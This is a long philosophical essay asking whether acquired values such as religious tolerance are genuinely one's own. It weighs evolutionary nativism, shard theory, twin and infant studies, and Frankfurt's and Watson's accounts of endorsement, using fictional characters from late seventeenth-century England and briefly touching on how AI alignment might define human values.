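David Hume observed that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Tooby and colleagues apply this to learning. A child's eyes and ears can detect that something is red or loud, but not that it is worth having, because its worth depends on the observer. A human infant is something to care for if you are its mother, a meal if you are a predator, and a home if you are a louse. A learner with no preferences could collect facts about the infant forever without coming to want anything. They conclude that natural selection must have built some preferences into the brain, because a child couldn't start learning what to want without them.

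Their examples include preferring living children to dead ones, approval to disapproval, and understanding to confusion. They think the list is long, because the standards that work for one kind of choice fail for another. Flavour, for example, is a useful standard for choosing food but not friends. But they accept that people derive many values from other values. They see no need for an inborn motive to walk, for instance, because people walk to reach things they already want.

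Tolerance seems to be a means to other things people want, like walking, rather than a basic motive like hunger. Thomas wants safety, profitable voyages and the goodwill of his partner, and being tolerant helps him get all of them. If these motives are enough to explain his tolerance, there is no reason to suppose that he also has an inborn motive to tolerate other religions. The century of religious war before him also makes such a motive hard to believe in.

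The argument about learning is a good one, and even people who think the mind starts out nearly blank usually allow for a few inborn likes and dislikes. But it only shows that some values come first, and a value can come later without being less genuine. A woman might take up the violin as a child to please her father and still play every evening, alone, twenty years after his death. Her inborn desire for approval explains why she began, but it would be odd to say that approval is what she really values. A nativist needs another reason to rank inborn motives above the values that grow out of them.

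### Universality, stubbornness and error

One possible reason to treat inborn values as basic is that everyone shares them. *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) reports considerable evidence from different cultures that people everywhere tend not to be sexually attracted to those they grew up with. A motive found in every society can't have come from an agreement particular to one town, although people may still have learned it, as they learn that water quenches thirst.

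Inborn motives are also hard to change. Tooby and colleagues cite research from the 1960s on the fears of children in American cities. The children were often afraid of snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely of cars, stoves and stairs, which were the real local dangers and which their parents presumably warned them about constantly. Tolerance is fragile by comparison. If a person's real values are the ones that survive pressure, inborn motives have an advantage. But many people who are terrified of spiders would gladly lose the fear, and we would not say it reveals what they truly care about.

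The best reason for this view is that evolutionary psychology seems to explain how people can be wrong about what to want. Natural selection shaped human motives mostly while people lived as hunter-gatherers, and a motive that worked well then may work badly now, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. The usual example is the taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when both were scarce but can lead to diabetes now that they are plentiful. A nativist can say that the motive has gone wrong, and explain why, without merely expressing a preference for a different diet.

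The same reasoning might apply to Étienne, the cloth merchant who would help burn down the Huguenot meeting house if the king allowed it. Suspicion of outsiders may have protected a band of a few dozen people, but it is a poor guide in a kingdom of millions, where outsiders weave the cloth he sells.

Such explanations are easier to invent than to test. Nettle and Scott-Phillips, who are sympathetic to evolutionary psychology, think the simple story about sugar is false. The body regulates how much sugar people want. In rich countries obesity mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while people who can afford whatever food they like are more likely to be slim. A better explanation may be that appetite responds to how reliable the food supply seems. If so, the motive is more flexible than the simple story implies, and it is harder to tell when it has gone wrong.

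Even a correct account of mismatch would not settle what to do about it. Contraception defeats the evolved function of sexual desire, but few people think couples who use it are making a mistake. Hannah's willingness to defend people she will never meet could be a mismatch too, if the underlying motive evolved for dealing with neighbours who could return the favour. People can use evolutionary theory to identify a motive that no longer does what it evolved to do, but they have to draw on their other values to decide whether to correct it or be glad of it.

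### Could evolutionary psychology define human values?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people would want, need to know what "human values" are before a system can learn them. One recent proposal is to use evolutionary psychology to define human values as people's evolved tendencies to prefer some outcomes to others. Some of these tendencies serve a person and their relatives directly, like wanting all the money in the bank. Others are compromises that let people live together, like accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else.

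These tendencies would give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Nearly everyone ranks human survival above extinction. But people have no shared inborn answer about how much freedom to give up for a close-knit community, so many societies are compatible with the same human nature. If Bristol forbids Catholics to hold office and Amsterdam lets them worship behind house fronts, the definition may not rank either city above the other.

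This view has some appeal because it makes what people value partly a scientific question and does not require anyone to settle the old disputes of moral philosophy first. But it would leave out much of what people care about most, which is often what they disagree about. Étienne and Hannah both want to live, eat and keep their children safe, but a definition limited to those values would omit the dispute over toleration.

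In this proposal, conditional adaptations are meant to account for some of these differences. These are evolved tendencies to develop differently under different conditions. Suppose that people who grow up in a dangerous society come to care more about cohesion and less about individual freedom. If natural selection favoured this pattern, the innate value is the whole rule: if your society was in danger when you were young, give more weight to cohesion. Two people can then share the same innate rule but have different values because they grew up in different surroundings.

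This is a reasonable idea. Nettle and Scott-Phillips point out that evolutionary psychologists have never had to predict fixed behaviour, because an animal that acted the same way in all circumstances would not do well. These psychologists expect people to respond in similar ways to similar surroundings. For example, everyone may share the tendency to develop an aversion to childhood companions, but whom they feel it toward depends on who lived with them as children.

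Hannah's tolerance might have a similar explanation. Perhaps people have an evolved rule for deciding whom to treat as one of their own, and seeing Presbyterians at the family table from infancy led her to include them. Tooby and colleagues describe evidence that people have an evolved system for sorting others into alliances, and that they notice race largely because this system uses it as a sign of who sides with whom. If so, people are born with a tendency to sort others but learn which categories to use. This fits fairly well with England in 1689, when a shared enemy led people to treat Dissenters as fellow Protestants.

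The rule about danger and cohesion fits less well, because it doesn't specify whom to cohere with. Anglicans could choose to side with Presbyterians against Catholics only on the basis of what they had learned about politics and religion. The rule is also hard to reconcile with ARK's finding that the generation that lived through the Troubles was the most willing to live in mixed neighbourhoods, though age may explain that.

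A more fundamental problem is that anyone can write such a rule for any value. If people raised among peaceful Presbyterians become tolerant, we can say that they have an innate rule to become tolerant when raised among peaceful Presbyterians. We can do the same for the boy whose teachers train him to hate heretics. Every value that anyone has acquired then counts as innate, so we can no longer use "innate" to distinguish some values from others, and Étienne's hatred is as basic as Hannah's tolerance.

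To avoid this, a nativist can count only rules that natural selection favoured *as* rules. Nettle and Scott-Phillips use reading to make a similar distinction. People can learn to read only because they have evolved abilities to understand language and tell small shapes apart, but natural selection never favoured reading itself, so reading is a derived ability. Tolerance of heresy seems to be derived too. Our ancestors made alliances and returned favours long before any state enforced a creed, and people probably use those older abilities when they learn to put up with a rival church. Under this stricter definition, innate and acquired values are still distinct, but Hannah's tolerance is acquired. Conditional adaptations can therefore explain why people are able to become tolerant without making tolerance a basic value.

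Some critics of the proposal also object that evolved motives favour one's own tribe, and that concern for all human beings is a late and unusual development. A defender can reply that people who depend on strangers across the world, and whose enemies have nuclear weapons, should think of the whole species as their tribe. That is good advice, but it relies on people reasoning about their situation, and anyone who follows it is overruling an inborn motive for a better reason.

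### Can genes specify a value about something people have to learn?

The argument so far depends on natural selection being able to build in a motive about almost anything that mattered to survival. Two AI researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, questioned this in 2022 in their "shard theory" of how people come to value things. They think the brain starts with fairly crude reward circuits and learns nearly everything else. *Shard theory*, a later essay that compares the theory with findings in psychology and neuroscience, retells their example of a baby who likes juice. The sweetness is rewarding, so the baby learns to grab the pouch. Later it learns to go looking for the pouch, and then to think about where the pouch might be. Each step leaves a learned influence on behaviour that becomes active in certain situations. Turner and Pope call these influences shards and think human values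 consist of them.

Turner and Pope argue that genes do not directly produce the fear of death or many other values. Genes can help build a circuit that makes sweetness pleasant, because sugar touches the tongue in the same way in everyone and the nerves from the tongue run to predictable places. But nobody senses death in this way. A child has to learn the idea of death, which ends up in brain cells that probably differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify in advance which cells to connect to fear.

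People born blind illustrate the problem. They care about others like anyone else, but their brains organise themselves quite differently from those of sighted people. An inherited circuit that responded to activity in the place where sighted people represent other human beings might well not respond when a blind person thinks about someone.

If the argument works for death, it works even better for toleration, because Hannah can't value toleration without the ideas of a church, an error and a conscience, and she has to learn all three.

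Tooby and colleagues had suggested an answer to this kind of worry in 2005, which they call "minimal sufficient specification". An inherited circuit needs only a cue that reliably picks something out, not an adult's full idea of it. For example, a simple cue that separates males from females could be enough to start the development of sexual attraction, and the person's richer ideas about men and women would form around it later. A circuit for avoiding snakes could start from the way they look and move. This is plausible for snakes, but it is hard to think of a cue that would pick out heretics, since Samuel, for example, looks and sounds much like any other Bristol shipowner.

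The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, replied that Turner and Pope had misunderstood how evolution works. Some genetic variants lead to slightly different brains, and the variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common. This process doesn't require genes to locate anything in a finished brain. Miller thinks the argument about death would also imply that natural selection couldn't have shaped the heart or spine. It has shaped both, even though genes have no access to those finished body parts either.

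Miller is right that evolution can produce a reliable result by a route no one understands. But as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Turner and Pope were asking about development, not evolution. Babies have a blink reflex at birth, so there is presumably a fairly direct genetic recipe for it. They aren't born fearing death in the abstract or wanting dollar bills, so whatever genes contribute to those must work through what the child learns. Turner agreed that natural selection could favour people who grow up to care more about their own group. He denied only that it could do so through a circuit specific to one particular thought.

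The two sides ended the exchange closer than they had seemed. Miller said that development relies on regular features of the world, as lungs need air to grow properly, but that he would not call this learning. Turner and Pope would call much of it learning. On either description, some values could develop in practically everyone. So the genome argument does not refute nativism in Tooby and colleagues' sense of "innate", though it does count against the idea that genes contain a finished set of values which society then covers over.

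Shard theory has gaps of its own. The essay that checked it against psychology notes that a dog given the same experiences as a child would end up with quite different values, so the inherited starting point must matter a good deal. It also points out that people take most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from other people, and not from rewards they have felt themselves. Hannah never had to lose a ship with a Presbyterian to learn what her grandfather learned, because her parents told her. (How people teach one another values is the subject of a later position.)

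### Do babies prefer those who help?

Nativists would have better evidence if infants showed moral preferences before anyone could teach them. The psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to find such a preference in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer and recorded which one they reached for. All 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

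Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn found that 75% of nine-month-olds preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate that result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

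The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results from 37 laboratories, which tested more than a thousand infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and got usable data from 567. About 49% of those who saw the helping and hindering scenes chose the helper, as we would expect if they chose at random. The researchers concluded that the preference in the hill study is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

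This does not show that infants are indifferent to helping. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in 2026, used a scene with a ball, measured where infants looked, and found a preference for helpers. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the first ten years of ManyBabies, warns that larger samples can't overcome every limitation of infant research methods. But the hill study was the most famous evidence for an inborn moral sense, and it is no longer reliable evidence.

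Even a strong preference for helpers would only partly support the nativist view. By eleven months, infants have had a lot of experience of people helping them, so they may have learned the preference. Approving of helpers is also compatible with any amount of intolerance. Étienne, for example, approves of helpers and thinks that a king who suppressed heresy would be helping.

### What twin studies measure

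Twin studies look at what makes people differ. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in some trait, and their parents did not treat them more alike in ways that affect it, the extra resemblance is probably genetic. Researchers express the result as heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences:

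heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

In 2005 the psychologist Laura Koenig and colleagues published a study of how religious American men were, based on 169 pairs of identical twins and 104 pairs of fraternal twins, with an average age of about 33. The correlation between twins was 0.62 for identical pairs and 0.42 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough heritability estimate of 40%. Using a fuller statistical model, the researchers estimated heritability at 44% and the contribution of the environment the twins had shared at 18%. The men also reported how religious they had been while growing up. For those years, heritability was only 12% and the shared environment accounted for 56%. Their memories may have been unreliable, but the pattern makes sense because adults can stop going to the church their parents took them to as children.

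Miller cites a lot of similar evidence. A 2015 analysis combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49%. Personality traits are about 40% heritable, and Miller reports mild to moderate figures for a wide range of traits related to values. He also notes that heritability often rises with age. He takes all this as evidence against shard theory, because if the theory were true, he would expect genes to have less influence as experience accumulates.

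But Pope had never expected genes to matter so little. He replied that, at a rough guess, they explain about half the variation in any trait, including values. The two could agree on the number because heritability does not measure how much of a value comes from learning.

Heritability describes differences within a particular population. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, but most of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low. Heritability can also change without any change in people's genes. Suppose genetic differences and differences in upbringing each contribute one unit of variance to how tolerant people in a town are. Heritability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The town then sends all its children to the same school, which cuts the variance from upbringing to a quarter of a unit. Heritability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%.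 The children may be learning more of their tolerance from teachers than before, but the remaining differences between them are mostly genetic.

The figure also doesn't explain why one population differs from another. Even if Étienne's France and Hannah's Bristol had the same distribution of genes and the same heritability of tolerance, the whole difference between them could be due to history. A 1999 study by the psychologist Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues found that families and their surroundings mainly determine which religion Americans belong to, while genes moderately influence their religious attitudes and how often they worship. Ruth, for example, is Protestant because her parents are, though her genes may affect how much time she spends in church.

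### How a learned value can be heritable

Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose account of the brain influenced shard theory, explained in the same discussion how genes can affect values that people have to learn. He imagined a girl called Alice, whose inborn sense of what is rewarding would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. Her childhood is sheltered and she never encounters those ideas, so she isn't authoritarian as a child. As an adult she reads more, moves around and meets all kinds of people, and sooner or later she hears the arguments for authoritarianism and finds them more appealing than most people would. An identical twin raised elsewhere might well end up with similar opinions. The opinions are heritable, although both twins had to learn them, and their heritability rises with age because people need time to find the ideas that suit their temperament.

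The same could happen with tolerance. Suppose Hannah inherited a calm temperament and her brother an anxious one. She enjoys visiting Samuel's family and goes every week, while he finds strangers tiring and stays at home. By age thirty, she has dozens of Presbyterian friends and he has none. A geneticist who studied enough families like theirs would find that tolerance is partly heritable. But there would be no gene for tolerance, and in a town without Presbyterians, the same calm temperament might have made Hannah content to persecute people.

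Miller expects that future AI systems will be able to predict a person's values to some extent from their genome and their relatives. If the prediction differs from the values the person now professes or acts on, Miller thinks it might mean that propaganda has alienated the person from their own instincts, or that they have heroically overcome those instincts through education. He leaves open whether an AI system should give more weight to the predicted values or the current ones.

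The genetic evidence can't answer that question, because it would look the same in both cases. To tell indoctrination from education, we would have to know what happened to the person and what they now think of it. A prediction from genes is also only an estimate of how people with similar genes tend to turn out in a certain kind of society. If Ruth is more tolerant than we would predict from her genes, that doesn't mean her genuine self is less tolerant.

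### What nativism implies about Étienne, Thomas and Hannah

Étienne does not value tolerance, so the question of whether that value is his own does not arise. His desire for peace comes from grief for his brother and fear for himself, which are basic if anything is. But his hostility to the Huguenots probably has inborn roots too, in loyalty to his own side and concern for his neighbours' souls. Nativists could say that he is mistaken about hell, or that his hostility is a mismatch. But if he is not mistaken about the facts, they have no clear reason to treat the hostility as less genuinely his than the desire for peace.

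Thomas's case fits the view best. Samuel kept his word to him when it was costly, and people probably have an evolved readiness to trust someone who does that. Thomas's tolerance is one form of this trust, so a nativist can call it his own even though it came about through a war and a lost ship. The view also explains why his tolerance doesn't extend to Catholics, none of whom has ever paid a debt to him.

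Hannah is the difficult case for nativists. Her tolerance presumably began with love for her parents and a wish for their approval, which are inborn motives if any are. But she would now defend the Presbyterian chapel even against her own family. They can look for another inborn motive behind this, such as sympathy or a sense of fairness, and they may find one. If they don't, they have to conclude that her tolerance is less genuine than her grandfather's, although she would sacrifice more to keep it.

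## The view that a value is one's own if one endorses it now

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire or value belongs to a person if they endorse it now, however they came to have it. On his account, whether Hannah's tolerance is her own depends on what she now thinks of it. A nativist would instead have to look for an inborn motive behind it.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt first set out this view in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). He calls desires for things like food, rest or revenge first-order desires. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A student who is bored by her work, for example, may want to want to do it.

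A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Usually, though, people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks that only a being with such volitions is a person in the full sense.

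Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to win. By identifying with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the craving that defeats him is a force other than his own. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thinks all very young children and all nonhuman animals are wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. He is as helpless as the other two, but he has made the desire for the drug his own.

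Thomas might resemble the unwilling addict, though he resists more successfully. Suppose he still feels a flash of pleasure whenever he hears that a Dissenter has gone bankrupt. He is ashamed of the feeling and never lets it affect how he trades. On Frankfurt's account, Thomas's goodwill towards Dissenters is more truly his own than this pleasure, because he has rejected the pleasure.

### Caring about something and being unable to betray it

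Values last longer than cravings, so Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, explains lasting commitment through the idea of caring. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and feel they have let themselves down if they neglect it. Someone with an idle wish to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the wish, but Hannah would be alarmed to find that she no longer cared what happened to the Presbyterian chapel.

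People don't have to examine a desire before it can be theirs. Frankfurt thinks we accept most of our desires without noticing, sometimes gladly and sometimes in "weary resignation". On this view, Hannah's tolerance can be her own even though she can't remember deciding to be tolerant. But people do have to refuse to accept the desires they object to. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. He denies that this would give him even a weak reason to do it. He thinks it would only give him the problem of keeping the desire from affecting what he does.

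A person is wholehearted if they want to be moved by the desires that move them and have no conflicting desire at any higher level. Wholehearted people find some acts unthinkable, a constraint Frankfurt calls "volitional necessity". Hannah is strong enough to nail the chapel door shut, and someone might even convince her that she ought to, but when she tried, she would find that she couldn't go through with it. The unwilling addict can't help what he does either, but he wishes he could, whereas Hannah fully endorses her inability.

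Frankfurt thinks these necessities come from love, by which he means an involuntary concern for something for its own sake. People can love a tradition or a moral ideal as well as a person, and love "can have anything as its cause". Frankfurt says that practically everyone loves being alive, uninjured and in contact with other people, that these loves belong to human nature from the start, and that many of our more detailed interests grow out of them. Nativists would agree with this part of his view. But other loves depend on a person's own character and experience. These may come and go during a lifetime, but they also bind the person while they last.

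### Why history makes no difference

Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because their own choices helped to form them. Frankfurt disagrees, and thinks people become responsible for a trait by identifying with it, whether or not they caused it: "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". A man who once trained himself to despise Presbyterians can later renounce his contempt and fight it. He is still to blame for having produced the contempt, but if it persists, it does so against his will.

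It follows that a value acquired because of war can be as much a person's own as any other. Thomas would probably never have become tolerant if Louis XIV had kept the peace, but his tolerance is still his own if he is wholehearted about it. Being inborn does not make a value more a person's own either. A woman born with a strong suspicion of strangers can disown it and make her learned hospitality her own.

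Frankfurt applied the same reasoning to values that someone implants on purpose. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) quotes his reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer about a manipulator who gives a person an entirely new character. Frankfurt says the manipulated person is morally responsible for what they go on to do. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or another person's designs.

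If someone rearranged Étienne's brain in the night, he could go to bed hating the Huguenots and wake up with Hannah's values. He would be surprised, but on reflection he might find that his new tolerance fits everything else he now cares about, and be glad to have it. On Frankfurt's view, the tolerance would then be his own. Frankfurt doesn't excuse the manipulator, however. In the 1971 essay he compares such cases to a light that two people turn on at the same moment with separate switches. Each is fully responsible, although neither is solely responsible.

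### Watson's alternative: what a person judges to be good

Gary Watson agrees that people can be at odds with their own desires, but he explains the conflict differently. In a 1975 essay, he distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which involves judging it to be good. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath yet see no good in doing so, not even a small good outweighed by the child's life.

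Watson thinks a person can desire something without valuing it at all, and that this doesn't happen only with sudden urges. He describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. By contrast, someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life might still think that sex is good and that giving it up is a loss.

Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations by which they judge what to do, from their motivational system, the considerations that actually move them. He holds that people are free to the extent that they act on their values. He describes a person's values as the ends and principles they would put forward, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have worked this out in full, but he thinks nearly everyone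 has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

This helps with acquired values, because upbringing can produce values or mere desires. Watson's example is someone who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong. They may still shrink from divorce, and feel guilty at the thought of it, when they no longer see any reason to stay married. Suppose a cousin of Hannah's learned about religious freedom from the same relatives. He would feel sick with guilt if he helped to close the chapel, but when he thinks calmly about it, he can't see why it should stay open. He has an acculturated aversion to intolerance. Hannah learned tolerance in the same way, but she values it, and the difference is that she now judges it to be good.

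Frankfurt thinks people can love something without judging it good. Parents love children they know to be unremarkable, and a person can admit that opera is valuable without caring about it. Watson's account seems better for values in particular, because to value something is to treat it as *worth* wanting. Frankfurt's account makes it easier to count a new value as Thomas's own, since he can't explain what changed his mind. But Thomas could meet Watson's standard too. He needs only a sincere judgement that it would be wrong to close Samuel's chapel, not a theory of religious liberty, and he was willing to defend that judgement in public.

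### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

Suppose Thomas's desire to protect the chapel is his own because he has a second-order desire in favour of it. What makes the second-order desire his own? If the answer is a third-order desire, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

Watson argues that higher-order desires can't settle which desires are a person's own, because they are only more desires. If two of Thomas's desires conflict, a second-order desire adds another desire to the conflict, but being second-order doesn't make it any more his own. He might not care whether it prevails, and would then be a wanton with respect to his second-order desires.

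Frankfurt saw that one could keep asking whether a person endorses each higher-order desire. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question needs an answer. A man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work needn't ask whether he wants to want to want it. Watson thinks Frankfurt is either stopping the series arbitrarily or admitting that the commitment matters and the levels don't. People also usually commit themselves to courses of action, not to desires. When his parish debates the chapel, Thomas asks whether closing it would be right, not which of his desires he would like to act on. Once he has an answer, he will naturally want it to prevail over any leftover resentment, so the second-order desire comes from his value and does not create it.

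Watson is probably right about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes a later shift in Frankfurt's work from higher-order desires to a separate attitude of "satisfaction". If it is enough that a person accepts a desire and nothing in them resists it, the regress stops, because the absence of resistance doesn't need further approval. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that Frankfurt escapes the regress but argues that satisfaction is too weak to be what makes someone a person. One worry is that the wanton addict doesn't resist his desires either. Frankfurt can answer that the wanton doesn't care what moves him, whereas a satisfied person does and would resist a desire they disapproved of. This distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to apply to someone whose desires have never troubled them.

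Watson stops the regress in another way. A person can reject any one of their values, but only by relying on others they keep. Hannah might give up tolerance if she became convinced that God forbade it, because she would still value obedience to God. She could not reject all her values at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to judge them.

### When someone else produced the endorsement

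Neither answer helps much if a person's whole standpoint is the result of indoctrination. Watson raises this problem in his introduction to the anthology, asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the desires they want to have. In Aldous Huxley's novel, the state conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. Brainwashing seems to need a different treatment from compulsion, since a brainwashed person may feel no conflict. Watson adds that the objection applies to his own essay as well as to Frankfurt's.

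*Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a woman who grows up in a society that teaches her that women should be subordinate to men. She thinks about her life, judges it to be good and approves of her own submissiveness. Many people would say that she also needs to examine the standards behind that judgement. But she would have to use other standards to do so, and those may come from the same upbringing.

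Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody chooses the character they start with. If a person had to have controlled, at some earlier time, what they would be like today in order to act freely today, then to be free at that earlier time they would have needed control at a time before that, and so on back to before they were born. So if anyone is ever free, they must at some point act freely from a character they did not choose. Cyr concludes that a manipulated person can also act freely from such a character, although he grants that they are less free than an ordinary adult who has had years to revise their character.

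He illustrates this with Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Treatment for a brain tumour leaves a man called Mark unable to feel pleasure. Years later a doctor gives him an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and he finds that he loves every kind of music and thinks everyone beautiful. He then uses software to adjust his tastes, and deliberately falls in love with a woman who walks into the bookshop where he works. When he tells her about the network, she leaves him because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark comes to think his case is less unusual than it looks, because everyone has to make a life out of what their ancestors and chance have given them.

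Cyr's argument is a good reply to the complaint that Hannah didn't choose her upbringing. But it doesn't show that all unchosen upbringings are alike. Hannah's parents presumably answered her questions, but the elders of the closed sect described earlier punished the woman who grew up there for asking any. Frankfurt can't appeal to this difference, because it lies in the past.

It doesn't help Frankfurt to say that Hannah could now reconsider her tolerance while the woman in the sect can't reconsider her obedience. He treats this sort of inability as a sign of a person's deepest commitments, and Hannah has it too. She can't bring herself to close a chapel, just as the woman in the sect can't bring herself to question an elder. If both are wholehearted, he has to say that both values are their own.

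This conclusion is easier to accept if we separate whether a value is someone's own from whether it has authority. The woman's obedience may be hers even though the elders wronged her, and outsiders need not defer to it. But Frankfurt thinks that for the person herself, wholehearted love is the only legitimate authority on what to care about. She can still discover that she has misunderstood the elders or herself, or that her obedience conflicts with her love for her children. But if she learns all the relevant facts and remains wholehearted, he thinks there is nothing else for her to get right.

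Many philosophers find this view too permissive. Alfred Mele and John Christman argue that whether a value is one's own depends partly on how it formed. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls this approach procedural, in contrast to Frankfurt's structural one. Susan Wolf objects that even a person's deepest self may be insane.

### Tolerating a faith one wishes would disappear

Suppose Ruth keeps the peace with the Catholics in her town and would defend their church, but would be delighted if they all became Protestants. She may seem ambivalent, and Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, quote Frankfurt calling ambivalence "a disease of the will". If Ruth is ambivalent, she is not wholehearted, and it becomes doubtful that her tolerance is fully her own.

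The problem would affect every tolerant person, not just Ruth, since tolerance always includes an objection. If objecting to something while accepting it made a person ambivalent, nobody could be wholeheartedly tolerant, and tolerance would be a uniquely bad candidate for a value of one's own.

But Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence in Frankfurt's sense as identifying with an inconsistent set of desires, which takes more than mixed feelings. A reluctant smoker who disowns the craving isn't ambivalent, because she identifies only with her desire to stop. Ruth does identify with both of her attitudes, since she thinks she is right to object to Catholic doctrine and right to leave Catholics free. Yet the attitudes are consistent because they have different objects. She wants Catholics to give up their faith, and she wants nobody to force them to. Both wishes would come true if all Catholics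 changed their minds freely. If they never do, one of her wishes will go unsatisfied, but that wouldn't make the two wishes inconsistent.

Her two attitudes may even have the same source. Forst (2017), in *Toleration and Democracy*, notes that the reasons for objecting and for accepting may be of the same or different kinds. Ruth might object to the Mass because she thinks it dishonours God, and object to banning it because she thinks forced worship dishonours God too. She can endorse both attitudes without contradiction and would be sorry to lose either. If she stopped caring about doctrine, she would see that as a weakening of her faith.

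If she hoped that a new government would drive the Catholics out and spare her the trouble, she would be wishing for their suppression, which is incompatible with wanting them to be free. Her neighbour Walter does have such conflicting desires. When he hears the Catholic bells on Sunday, he wants the council to close the church and thinks he is right to want it. On Monday he works beside Catholics, wants the council to leave them alone, and thinks he is right about that too. He disowns neither desire. On Frankfurt's account, there is no definite answer to what Walter really wants, so his tolerance is at best partly his own.

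Walter would not necessarily be better off wholehearted. Feldman and Hazlett describe Sergio, who half loves his boyfriend and half wants to leave him, and who would be miserably lonely if he left. They argue that this situation is common and that Sergio's ambivalence is better for him than the wholeheartedness that would end the relationship. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* also criticises the ideal of a harmonious self, and recommends humility instead. In a town that has just stopped fighting, many people may be like Walter, and his Catholic neighbours are safer with him than with a wholehearted persecutor. Frankfurt could agree with all of this, since he accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to be drawn in several directions, but he would deny that Walter has made up his mind.

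### Étienne, Thomas and Hannah

Étienne fails the test because he does not hold the value. He leaves the Huguenots alone to avoid punishment, and he has no desire to want them left alone for any other reason. It does not matter that his restraint began with a war and a king's threats. If the same war had led him to care about the Huguenots' freedom, and he endorsed that concern, it would be as much his own as his grief for his brother. His actual hostility is his own, provided that he endorses it.

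On this view, Thomas's goodwill towards Presbyterians is his own, because he endorses it and is ashamed of the ill will he has left. He does not need to trace this tolerance to an inborn motive or explain how losing a ship produced it. By the same test, his wish to keep Catholics out of public life may be just as much his own.

On Frankfurt's view, Hannah's tolerance is as genuine as her grandfather's, because she cares about religious freedom, would defend it on reflection, and can't bring herself to act against it. This is more plausible than the conclusion nativists may have to accept. But if her parents had just as successfully raised her to hate Presbyterians, and she now approved of her hatred on reflection, Frankfurt would have to say that the hatred was hers too.

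## The view that a value is one's own if it was formed in the right way

Ann and Beth teach philosophy in the same department. Ann works all day, every day, and is happy doing it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that a good life needs more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann is. Both women now fully approve of their way of life when they reflect on it.

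The philosopher Alfred Mele published this story in 1995 as an objection to views like Frankfurt's. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) gives a simpler version, in which Beth comes out of her manipulation wanting to study and wanting to want to study. Ann and Beth have the same desires and the same attitude to them, so anyone who looks only at their present states of mind has to give the same verdict on both. Yet many people would say that Ann's devotion is her own and that Beth's, at least on the first morning, is the dean's doing. If they are right, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on the past. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* lists several philosophers who hold such a view about autonomy, or self-government, which they think requires the absence of certain kinds of manipulation in a person's history.

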